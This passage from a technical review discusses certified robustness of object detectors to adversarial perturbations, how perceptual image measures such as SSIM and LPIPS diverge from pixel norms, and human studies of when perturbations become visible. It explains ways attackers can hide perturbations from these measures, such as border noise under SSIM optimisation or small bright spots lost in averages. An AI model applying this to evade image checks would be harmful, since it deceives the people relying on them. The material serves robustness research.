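The exact method clearly helps, but every limit in the table is below a quarter of a level, so the guarantee doesn't cover changing even one input value by a single level. Because a change's L∞ norm is never larger than its L2 norm, an L∞ guarantee of 0.0004 also implies an L2 guarantee, but only of 0.0004.

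The networks were also small. Each returned one box, with no confidence score or non-maximum suppression. Complete verification of ordinary networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues explain, so researchers must simplify either the detector or the calculation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test based on YOLOv2 with a much smaller network inside. An image passes if at least one box still locates the object with enough confidence, so fabricated boxes do not count against it.

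### How large is the guaranteed region?

Median smoothing has the most relevant guarantee because it uses the L2 norm and works with full-size detectors. Its radius of 0.36 must refer to pixel values from 0 to 1, since its noise of 0.25 would be invisible on a scale of 0 to 255 and would hardly require a network to remove it. On the 0 to 255 scale, the radius is 92 levels, which is an RMS change of about 0.1 levels in a 640 by 480 colour image.

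| Change to a 640 by 480 image | RMS change in levels |
|---|---|
| Certified radius of Chiang and colleagues | 0.10 |
| Rounding every value to a whole level | 0.29 |
| LGP after 150 steps, from its PSNR-B | up to 1.7 |
| Any attack with an L∞ limit of 8 | up to 8 |

An attacker could reach the certified radius by changing 0.9% of the image's values by one level each. Rounding a computed image to whole levels, as an ordinary image file requires, typically changes it by three times that radius.

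Most attacks in published benchmarks are much larger than the certified radius. Winter and colleagues ran PhantomSponges, a fabrication attack, with an L2 setting of 70. This probably refers to pixel values from 0 to 1, because otherwise the change would be smaller than rounding error. If so, the setting is about 190 times the certified radius.

The certified radius is still large enough to matter, because the attack that cut the ordinary SSD's score from 95.1 to 1.6 on runway images had an L2 budget of 1, less than three times that radius. Rounding would erase a change of this size if it were spread evenly over the image, but a change concentrated on a small runway could survive. So could a change in an image fed directly to the detector without first being saved to a file.

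The proof covers only perturbations inside the L2 ball. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost impossible to notice, and it should move the boxes by one pixel too. But if neighbouring pixels differ by 10 levels RMS, the shifted image is about 100 times the certified radius away from the original, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much the boxes change.

A change of that kind needs its own proof. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security value of certificates, describes smoothing as guaranteeing robustness to additive perturbations. Cohen and colleagues also verified uniform changes in brightness, where only one number varies, and certified 94.4% of the runway boxes when every pixel value rose by up to about one level. *COMMIT* (2024) handles structured changes to a scene by dividing their range into small intervals, calculating a lower bound on IoU for each, and taking the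 lowest bound.

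## How do perceptual measures differ from norms, and can they be fooled?

Two perturbations with the same L2 norm can look very different. Suppose every colour value in one copy of a 640 by 480 pixel colour photograph goes up or down by 2 levels at random. In another copy, a mid-grey square of 11 by 11 pixels becomes 100 levels brighter in all three channels and nothing else changes. The L2 norms of these changes are nearly equal, at 2 × √921,600 = 1,920 and 100 × √363 ≈ 1,905. Most people would miss the noise in the first copy, but nearly everyone would see the bright square in the second.

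The one-pixel shift from the previous section is the opposite case. The picture looks the same, but the L2 norm of the change is 9,600 if neighbouring pixels differ by 10 levels RMS.

| | Noise of ±2 | Bright square | One-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 1,920 | 1,905 | 9,600 |
| PSNR | 42.1 dB | 42.2 dB | 28.1 dB |
| What a viewer sees | Faint noise, if anything | An obvious spot | The same picture |

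The L∞ norm does distinguish the noise (2) from the spot (100), but it ignores how many pixels change, and shifting an image with sharp edges can make it very large. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that no single norm can explain how people judge similarity, because norms treat all pixels alike. He adds that removing a few important edges can greatly change what people see even when the norm of the change is small.

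### Why noise shows on sky but not on foliage

A faint pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern of similar scale and direction, an effect called contrast masking. Suppose pixel values have a standard deviation of 1 level in a patch of clear sky and 30 in a patch of foliage. Adding noise of ±2 levels raises these to 2.2 and 30.07, so the sky's contrast more than doubles while the foliage's hardly changes.

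The L2 norm adds up the squared changes wherever they fall, so it gives the same value for noise on sky as for the same noise on leaves. But the texture of leaves masks noise, making it harder to see, so an attack that is invisible on a picture of a forest may be easy to see on a picture of a runway. Masking is weaker when the noise and the texture differ in scale, so large soft blotches can remain visible on fine leaves.

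### How SSIM works

SSIM (structural similarity) compares the two images in small windows, usually 11 by 11 pixels, with more weight on the pixels near the centre:

1. Place the window at the same position in both images, x and y.
2. Compute the mean μ and variance σ² of the pixel values in each window, and the covariance σ_xy between the two.
3. Compare brightness, contrast and structure with the three fractions below, and multiply them.
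4. Repeat at every position and average the results.

$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2} \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_2/2}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2/2}$$

$$\text{SSIM} = l \cdot c \cdot s = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

For pixel values from 0 to 255, the usual constants are C₁ ≈ 6.5 and C₂ ≈ 58.5. They keep the fractions stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows have an SSIM of 1.

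If the perturbation leaves the window's mean unchanged, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{SSIM} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE in the window}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

In this case SSIM is just a squared error divided by the local contrast, and the division is what accounts for masking. For random noise that is unrelated to the picture, the results are:

| Noise | SSIM on sky | SSIM on foliage |
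|---|---|---|
| ±2 levels | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| ±8 levels | 0.49 | 0.97 |

SSIM also tolerates changes in brightness. If a window with a mean of 100 becomes 50 levels brighter, its SSIM is still 0.92.

However, averaging SSIM over windows hides local damage. The bright square touches 441 of roughly 300,000 windows, so even if SSIM were 0 in all 441, the average would be about 0.9985. Noise of ±2 on a photograph that is half sky and half foliage gives an average of 0.97. The image with the obvious bright square therefore scores as closer to the original than the image with faint noise. Reporting the lowest SSIM of any window along with the average would reveal the square.

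SSIM also handles small shifts poorly because it compares pixels at the same position. The one-pixel shift gives an SSIM of about 0.95 in foliage with a standard deviation of 30, but 0.61 in a softer texture with a standard deviation of 10 and the same differences between neighbouring pixels.

Papers should also state which version of SSIM they use. Some programs first convert the image to grey, which partly cancels independent noise in the three channels, so noise of ±2 levels per channel falls to about 1.3 levels RMS. Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) repeats part of the comparison on shrunken copies of the images, because what people can see depends on the size of the picture and their distance from it.

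### How LPIPS works

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the internal responses of a neural network to the two images, usually a network trained to classify photographs:

1. Run both images through the network and record the responses at several layers. At each layer, every position has a list of numbers, one per channel.
2. Scale each list to length 1.
3. Subtract the two lists at each position and multiply each channel by a weight.
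4. Square and add up the differences, average them over positions, and add the layers together.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, write this as

$$D(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| \omega_l \odot \big(\hat\theta^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat\theta'^{\,l}_{hw}\big) \big\|^2$$

where θ̂ and θ̂′ are the scaled responses to the original and perturbed images, l is the layer, H and W are the layer's height and width, and ω holds the channel weights. Researchers trained the weights on the choices of people who saw a reference patch and two distorted versions of it and picked the more similar one.

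For example, suppose a layer has four positions and two channels with weights 1 and 0.5. At one position the responses change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), and at the others they stay the same. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the weighted difference is (−0.2, 0.1). The squared length is 0.05, and averaging over the four positions gives 0.0125. If the responses had doubled to (6, 8) instead, scaling would have removed the change and the distance would be 0.

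LPIPS is a squared L2 distance between network responses instead of pixels. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes. Pooling reduces the effect of small shifts but doesn't remove it.

LPIPS has no natural unit, and its value depends on the image size and the network used to compute it (AlexNet and VGG are both common). It averages over positions, so here too a change in a small spot may barely affect the value. LPIPS is also itself a neural network, the kind of system that adversarial perturbations fool.

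### What other measures add

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses network responses, but it compares summary statistics of each response map over the whole image. Two pictures of the same lawn can therefore count as similar even if the blades of grass are in different places, much as they would to a person. This also makes DISTS less sensitive to exactly where a change occurred.

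MAD (most apparent distortion) is based on the assumption that people look at images in two ways. When the damage is barely visible, they search for it, so MAD estimates how much of the error would be visible given the local brightness and masking. When the damage is obvious, they judge how recognisable the picture still is, so MAD compares its texture statistics with the original's at several scales and directions. The second part gets more weight as the damage grows. In principle, this makes MAD well suited to adversarial perturbations, many of which are near the point where people start to notice them.

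IW-SSIM (information-weighted SSIM) replaces the plain average in the last step of SSIM with a weighted average. Places that carry more visual information, according to a statistical model of natural images, get more weight. The edges of the bright square should therefore count for more than their small area would suggest.

Norms treat the red, green and blue channels alike, but in the usual conversion to grey, a 10-level change in green alters brightness by 5.9 levels, while the same change in blue alters it by 1.1. CIEDE2000 separates the difference between two colours into lightness, colourfulness and hue, and adjusts each part for how well people can tell such colours apart. It compares one pair of colours at a time, so its average over an image doesn't account for masking, and neither does a norm.

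### Reading a score against harmless edits

An LPIPS of 0.067 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* by also measuring two harmless edits. Their attack targets models that answer questions about pictures, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
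|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95, nearly lossless | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Crop by two pixels and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS distance is about eleven times that of the JPEG compression and slightly below that of the crop. The crop scores far worse than the attack in SSIM, as expected, because SSIM is sensitive to shifts. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their perturbation as small but "not strictly imperceptible", because close inspection reveals it in a minority of images.

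The crop is a poor comparison for noise, even though the LPIPS scores are similar, because a viewer without the original can see added noise but wouldn't notice the crop. JPEG compression at several quality levels, or random noise with the same RMS change, would be more like the attack.

Individual images can also score far above the average. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran the attack on four models and three sets of questions. Mean LPIPS was between 0.051 and 0.080 in all twelve combinations, but the highest value for a single image was 0.385. The average is therefore a poor measure of the risk of being noticed if an attacker needs only one image to work.

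*RAID*, the benchmark for programs that recognise AI-generated pictures, shows how the scores change with the budget. The table gives the mean and standard deviation.

| L∞ budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

The spread is large enough that some images at a budget of 8 probably have a higher LPIPS than some at 16. *RAID* treats a low score only as evidence of low measured distortion, not as evidence that people can't see the change. That seems right, since neither measure has a visibility threshold.

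### When the measure becomes the objective

A perceptual measure can also replace the norm in the search for a perturbation. Early work on detectors moved towards this, though not always as far as its descriptions suggest. In *GLH*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that a norm reflects how a computer registers a perturbation, while SSIM and PSNR are closer to what the human eye sees. They use both measures to judge their attack on YOLOR, a relative of YOLOv5, but SSIM is not part of the loss. The attack instead limits the damage to the image by making each pixel's change proportional to its gradient and discarding very small or very large gradients.

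Its strongest setting keeps SSIM at 0.7 or above and removes about 90% of the detector's average precision. That limit is lenient, since SSIM in the RAID images averaged 0.85 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255, which is already a large perturbation.

*Towards a SSIM based Imperceptible Adversarial Attack Approach for Object Detection* (2024) uses SSIM in its search for a perturbation. At each step, the method computes a vanishing loss and the SSIM between the perturbed and original images, and uses the gradients of both. Against Faster R-CNN, it reduced the Wasserstein distance by at least 27.2% and the total variation distance by at least 1.6% compared with four other attacks. Of those four, only PGD is a standard whole-image attack. RPAttack and the two versions of DPAttack come from work on patches, so they are easy to beat on visibility.

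To compare measures of image change as attack objectives, Wang and colleagues modified C&W, an attack on image classifiers that minimises a weighted sum of an L2 distance and a loss for the wrong label. They replaced the L2 distance with PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, and all three versions fooled the classifier on every image. The PSNR version left obvious noise. The SSIM version left noise along all four sides of the picture but was less visible in the middle. The LPIPS version made much larger changes, which partly resembled a change in lighting, and Wang and colleagues judged these changes imperceptible based on sample images.

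The noise along the sides probably comes from the way programs compute SSIM. If a program averages SSIM over only the windows that fit inside the image, a pixel in the middle belongs to 121 windows of 11 by 11 pixels, while a pixel in the corner belongs to one. Changes near the border lower the average much less, so a search that minimises the loss of SSIM will put its changes there.

This is a general problem with using a measure as an objective. A good SSIM is some evidence of low visibility if the attack ignored SSIM, but much weaker evidence if it optimised SSIM, because optimisation steers the attack towards changes that the measure misses. The bright square is another such change, since it barely affects the average. An attack guided by one measure should therefore be evaluated with a different one, and preferably by some human viewers too.

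### Attacking the measures themselves

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily small perturbations can change the scores. They used sets of three images, a reference and two distorted versions, for which people had already chosen the version closer to the reference. They kept the 12,227 sets on which everyone agreed, then perturbed the closer version until the measure ranked it as the more distant one.

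Suppose the two versions have LPIPS distances of 0.10 and 0.30 from the reference. The attack changes the first version slightly in the direction that raises its distance fastest, and repeats this until the distance passes 0.30. The PGD attack could change each colour value by up to about 4 levels. Another attack changed just one pixel.

For each measure, the table counts only the sets where its ranking matched people's before the attack. WaDIQaM-FR is another neural-network measure of image quality.

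| Measure | Rankings flipped by PGD | Mean RMS change, in levels | Rankings flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 21% | 2.6 | 67% |
| L2 | 24% | 1.9 | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 1.8 | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 1.3 | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 1.0 | 66% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | almost 100% | 0.7 | 31% |

Every measure failed on some sets, but which measures were most robust depended on the attack. DISTS resisted PGD best, but changing a single pixel flipped two thirds of its rankings. WaDIQaM-FR failed almost completely under PGD but was second only to SSIM in resisting the one-pixel attack. LPIPS did badly under both attacks, even though it had agreed with people more often than L2 or SSIM before the images were attacked.

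The plain L2 distance did well against PGD because, by the triangle inequality, a perturbation can't change the L2 distance to the reference by more than its own L2 norm. A small perturbation can flip a ranking only when the two distances were already close. LPIPS has no comparably tight limit, because the network can amplify a small change in the pixels. On the sets that AlexNet LPIPS had ranked correctly, the average gap between its two distances was 0.169, so many of the flips probably required a larger change in LPIPS than the 0.067 that Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured for their whole attack.

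These results are limited to images of 64 by 64 pixels. Ghildyal and Liu call the perturbations imperceptible based on a low RMS change and their own inspection, but a single changed pixel could well be visible on a smooth surface. The attack also makes nearly identical images score as more different, which is less worrying for anyone judging adversarial images than the reverse. An attacker who wants to pass off a visible perturbation as invisible needs a low difference score for a change that people can see, and the border noise from the SSIM attack is more direct evidence that this can happen.

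Using a second measure helps, but perturbations made for one measure also affect others. Ghildyal and Liu attacked AlexNet LPIPS by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and kept 2,726 images on which they couldn't see the change. They then tested 18 other measures and variants on these images. The share of correct rankings that flipped ranged from 2% to 31%, and was highest for PIM, a network measure that earlier work had found robust to small shifts. When they added 20 steps of PGD, the range rose to between 10% and 43%, with 12% for L2, 26% for SSIM, 33% for DISTS and 43% for the VGG version of LPIPS. Computing LPIPS with a second network is therefore a weak check on the first.

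### Nine indices instead of one

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports nine quality indices for attacks on image classifiers, because single indices can give conflicting results on adversarial images and can be attacked by optimisation. Six of them, including PSNR, MS-SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, compare the perturbed image with the original. Two assess the perturbed image alone, and FID compares sets of images.

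The table shows how far four of these measures disagree for attacks with the same L∞ budget of 16/255. NIQE estimates how natural an image looks without needing the original. Lower values are better for LPIPS, NIQE and FID.

| Attack | Success rate | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.6 | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 26.9 | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
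| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 28.1 | 0.214 | 7.08 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 26.2 | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

PGD has the best LPIPS. OPS has the worst LPIPS but the best NIQE, so an author who reported only NIQE could present OPS as both the strongest attack and the least visible one. MDCSMEF beats MI-FGSM on PSNR, LPIPS and NIQE, but its FID is nearly twice as high.

Comparing attacks at equal budgets also makes the weaker ones look better than they are. PGD has low distortion at 16/255, but its success rate is only 32%. Dai and colleagues varied the budget and found that stronger attacks reach that rate with much smaller perturbations, which distort the image less than PGD's on the indices they plot. In a separate comparison, they computed perturbations on a transformer and matched several attacks at a success rate of about 63%. PS Attack had an LPIPS of 0.320, compared with 0.042 for a modified version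 of OPS, even though PS Attack uses a model of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change an observer can reliably detect.

The modification adds an L∞ penalty to the search while keeping the fixed budget. For MI-FGSM, this reduced LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and raised the success rate slightly, to 44.2%. The largest change to any pixel value generally stayed at 16/255. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty works by reducing the number of values that reach this limit, which the L∞ norm of the finished image doesn't measure.

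Across the seven modified attacks, LPIPS improved by 17.1% on average and MS-SSIM by 2.1%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the index. The nine indices are also not independent of each other. Several of them compare neural-network features, and Ghildyal and Liu's transfer tests suggest that such measures can fail together.

Dai and colleagues also chose the penalty strength separately for each attack, to get the best quality scores on the same 1,000 images they used for the results. This is a mild form of optimising against the indices, so the reported gains are probably somewhat optimistic. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that none of the nine indices matches human perception, and call studies with human subjects the natural next step.

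## Which measures agree with human observers?

The answer depends on what the observers have to judge. A researcher can ask whether an image differs from the original, how degraded it looks, or whether it looks modified when the original isn't there for comparison. The answers can differ for the same picture:

| Image | Differs from the original? | Looks degraded? | Looks modified on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
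| A red car recoloured blue | Yes | No | No |
| Faint noise on a clear sky | Yes, if the viewer can switch between the two | Slightly | Perhaps not |
| An untouched but oddly lit photograph | No | No | Perhaps |

A measure that predicts people's answers to one question may therefore not predict their answers to another. Many attack papers collect no human judgments. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, relied on norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception well.

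### When does a change become visible?

Sen and colleagues tested that assumption for the first question. If people judge changes by their L2 norm, each photograph has one L2 value at which a change becomes visible, whether the change is noise, a faded patch or a few altered pixels. If two kinds of change to the same photograph become visible at clearly different L2 values, people can't be using the L2 norm. The same reasoning works for any other measure, and it doesn't require knowing in advance the value at which changes become visible.

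Sixty-eight Amazon Mechanical Turk workers viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until the photograph looked just noticeably different, and could step back to the original at any time. Eight of the ten kinds of change raised dark colour values and lowered bright ones, all by the same number of levels, in a chosen part of the image. The other two used noise from PGD and from FGSM, a one-step attack that changes every value by the same amount. In four extra trials, the photograph suddenly became very noisy. The analysis includes only the 42 people who stopped close to that point every time.

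The table shows the norm at which the median participant noticed each change.

| Norm | Photograph | First change | Norm when noticed | Second change | Norm when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | FGSM noise | 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 |
| L2 | Macaw | PGD noise | 1,049 | The whole image | 4,402 |
| L∞ | Cat | 8 × 12 rectangle | 35 | 101 × 101 square | 12 |

If people judged changes by a row's norm, the two values in that row would be about equal. The differences are far too large to be chance, with p-values below 10⁻¹³. In the L2 row, participants noticed PGD noise at an RMS change of about 2 levels, but noticed an even change to the whole image only at 8.5. L0 fails because it ignores how strong each change is, and people noticed the large changes in the experiment only once they were strong enough.

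One comparison rules out every other norm of this family as well. When s values each change by a levels, the norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\, s^{1/p}$$

so two changes with the same s and the same a have equal norms for any p. On the cat, people noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 62 levels, but a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. Sen and colleagues suggest that viewers pay more attention to the eyes. The values around the eyes are also close together, though, so this comparison can't separate the effect of attention from that of clustering.

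In the panda image, participants noticed a change to a central square at 6 levels but a change to the whole image only at 9.5, perhaps because the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white fur. No norm predicts this result, because changing more values by the same amount increases every norm except L∞, which stays the same.

These tests reject exact agreement, which hardly any simple formula would achieve. The size of the mismatch is more informative. Sen and colleagues compared how much each measure varied across all the just-noticeable images, and the L3 norm varied least:

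$$\|\delta\|_3 = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^3\Big)^{1/3}$$

The two rectangular changes to the cat show why. A perfect measure would have a ratio of 1 in the last column.

| Norm | Small rectangle, 35 levels | Large square, 12 levels | Ratio of larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| L3 | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L∞ | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

L1 and L2 overrate the large faint change, L∞ overrates the small strong one, and L3 lies in between. L3 also separates the two images from the previous section that had nearly equal L2 norms, since the bright square has an L3 norm of about 713 and the noise of ±2 levels has one of about 195. But L3 is far from reliable, because its values when observers first notice the change differ by a factor of about 3.3 between the panda's central square and the whole-image change.

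SSIM failed the same kind of test on the panda, and the earth mover's distance, which compares the overall distributions of pixel values, failed it on the cat. Distances between responses in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an image classifier, failed too. On the macaw, the median distance at which observers noticed the change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise. The PGD attack targeted Inception V3, so a large shift in that network's responses is expected. This is a reason not to measure visibility with the network under attack. It is weaker evidence against LPIPS, which combines several layers and rescales their responses.

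### How degraded does the image look?

The L2 norm agrees much better with viewers when they rate different strengths of similar noise. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six attacks at five strengths each to 12 photographs, producing 360 perturbed images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each perturbed image next to its original and rated it from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). They knew which image was the original.

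The researchers averaged the 18 ratings for each image and compared the averages with 15 quality measures and three norms, so the correlations below are across individual images. Linear correlation is computed after fitting a curve from each measure to the ratings, and rank correlation depends only on the order of the images.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error, in grades |
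|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.28 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.36 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.42 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.53 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.61 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.858 | 0.942 | 0.68 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 | 1.12 |

MAD, which treats barely visible and obvious damage differently, was the best by every criterion. Fezza and colleagues call the L2 norm acceptable but rank it below the perceptual measures, which their table only partly supports. L2 has a higher rank correlation than SSIM and every other measure they tested except MAD and PSNR. It ties with PSNR because all the images were the same size, so the two measures put them in the same order. The gap between L2 and PSNR in linear correlation comes from the scale and the fitted curve, not from PSNR being a better model of human vision.

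L∞, which ignores how many pixels change, did worst by a wide margin, although it is the most common budget for attacks on detectors.

This seems to contradict Sen and colleagues, who found that L2 fails to match human judgments. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different kinds of changes. All six attacks in the rating study add noise computed from gradients, and a larger L2 norm usually makes such noise more visible. Sen and colleagues compared noise against faded rectangles and scattered dots. L2 appears to work well for ranking the strength of one kind of change but poorly for comparing different kinds.

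The high correlations are also partly due to the wide range of attack strengths, which ran from invisible noise to severe damage. FGSM's budget alone varied by a factor of 200. Almost any sensible measure can separate the two ends of that range. But an attacker who wants to avoid notice needs to distinguish a 5 from a 4 ("perceptible, but not annoying"), and the typical error is 0.53 grades, about half that difference. The 360 images also came from only 12 photographs, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

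### Single images and averages

Fezza and colleagues did not test LPIPS. The best-known evidence for it on adversarial images comes from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020). *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and people's answers to the first question, whether two images differ. Mechanical Turk workers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then answered "same" or "different". For identical control pairs, they answered "different" only 4.1% of the time.

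The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs. It covered seven attacks at three strengths each, including attacks that shift pixels, recolour the image or alter its JPEG compression. For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues computed the average LPIPS and the share of "different" answers, then correlated the two. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore based on at most 21 attack settings, not 2,800 individual image pairs.

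Averaging can raise a correlation a great deal. Here is an extreme example with three settings and three images each:

| Attack setting | LPIPS of the three images | Viewers who notice | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.2 and 20% |
| Medium | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 40%, 30%, 20% | 0.3 and 30% |
| Strong | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 50%, 40%, 30% | 0.4 and 40% |

The correlation is exactly 1 across the three averages but 0 across the nine images, because within each setting fewer people notice the change in images with higher LPIPS. Real data are unlikely to be this extreme. In a milder case, the attack setting accounts for half of the variation in both LPIPS and visibility, and the remaining variation in the two is unrelated. A correlation of 0.94 across averages would then be 0.47 across images.

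The 0.94 for LPIPS and the 0.977 for MAD are not comparable, because they come from different questions, attacks and units of analysis. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test MAD. Their result is good evidence that LPIPS can be used to choose strengths at which different kinds of attack are about equally visible on average, but weak evidence that it can tell whether people will notice the change in one particular image.

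LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet agreed best with the viewers, and those from a normally trained ResNet-50 came close. Even a network with random weights agreed with them better than L2 did. Much of the advantage seems to come from comparing local patterns instead of single pixels. The result also fits the explanation above for L2's mixed record, since Laidlaw and colleagues compared very different kinds of change, including slight pixel shifts, which produce disproportionately large L2 distances.

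Two of the seven attacks searched for perturbations within an LPIPS limit, and LPIPS still tracked visibility with these included. This gives some support for using LPIPS as a limit, though an average could hide individual images on which the search exploited a weakness in the measure. This version of LPIPS leaves out the trained channel weights and uses a plain distance instead of a squared one, so its values are on a different scale from those in the previous section.

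Of the five attacks in the same data that did not use LPIPS, those with an L2 limit fooled classifiers most often at a given level of visibility, even though each classifier had been trained against the attack used on it. A norm can therefore be a useful limit for an attacker even if it predicts visibility poorly across attacks.

### Which noise budgets can people see?

In most real settings, a person looking at a perturbed image has no original to compare it with. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people recruited online whether individual photographs of birds were perturbed. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four attacked with L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

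People nearly always missed the weakest perturbations. At 4/255, a majority of answers were correct, and at 8/255, more than 80% were. This matters for detectors because *TrackFlood* uses a budget of 8/255, and Chow and colleagues used roughly the same budget for images they called visually indistinguishable from the originals. Khanmohammadi and colleagues judged their perturbation at 8/255 harder to see, but they used a different attack and different pictures.

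The survey made the task easier than it would be in practice. Participants first saw examples of a clean image, a heavily perturbed one and a lightly perturbed one, so they knew what to look for. They also saw every bird five times and could learn what the clean version looked like. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that untrained operators could identify the cause of most failures at 8/255, but their participants were not quite untrained, since they had seen examples and expected noise.

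The just-noticeable-difference test gives a similar range. For FGSM noise on the panda, dividing the median L1 norm of 1,068,581 by the 268,203 colour values gives an average change of 4.0 levels. FGSM changes every value by about the same amount, so this corresponds to an L∞ budget of roughly 4/255. However, the result of 2 levels RMS for PGD noise on the macaw shows that 4/255 isn't a safe limit for every picture.

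Viewing conditions can greatly change how much noise goes unnoticed. The six election security experts mentioned earlier judged L∞ noise of 16/255 imperceptible, but they were looking at physical examples instead of image files on a screen.

The answer options given to observers can also change the apparent result. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied noise that stops image generators from learning a person's face. They showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs, 30 pairs for each of three noise budgets (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255), and asked which photograph was perturbed. Volunteers could answer the first, the second, or "both images are the same".

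Every pair contained a perturbed image, so "the same" was always wrong. A viewer who sees no difference and says so gets 0%, one who picks among the three answers at random averages 33%, and one who guesses between the two images averages 50%. An accuracy of 50% could mean that everyone was guessing between the two images, or that half of the viewers saw the noise every time and the other half never saw it and answered "the same". The usual chance level of 50% applies only when people must choose one of the two images.

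Xu and colleagues inspected the images themselves and found noise at 4/255 hard to see, while noise above 8/255 became visible when they zoomed in. Their judgment is more lenient than the bird survey's, which again shows how much visibility depends on the observer and how they view the image.

### Attacks without a norm limit

Some attacks don't use a norm and instead make changes meant to look natural, such as recolouring a wall. Their success depends entirely on the third question, whether the image looks modified when seen on its own. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 people. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

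Participants who passed a colour-vision test and a comprehension check each rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), giving 34,600 ratings in total. They saw one image at a time and did not necessarily see both versions of any photograph.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which counts an attack as imperceptible only if the data show that the mean ratings of real and attacked images differ by less than a set margin. They chose a margin of 0.2 points, based on how much the ratings of real images varied between samples. They did not use an ordinary significance test because a finding of no difference could mean either that the attack is invisible or that the study was too small.

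| Attack | Type | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, real images | Mean rating, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 |

All six attacks failed, and even AdvPP's gap of 1.11 points was more than five times the margin. The attacks targeted a classifier trained to resist adversarial noise, which may have required larger changes than an ordinary classifier would. The result also doesn't apply to faint, norm-limited noise, which none of the six attacks used.

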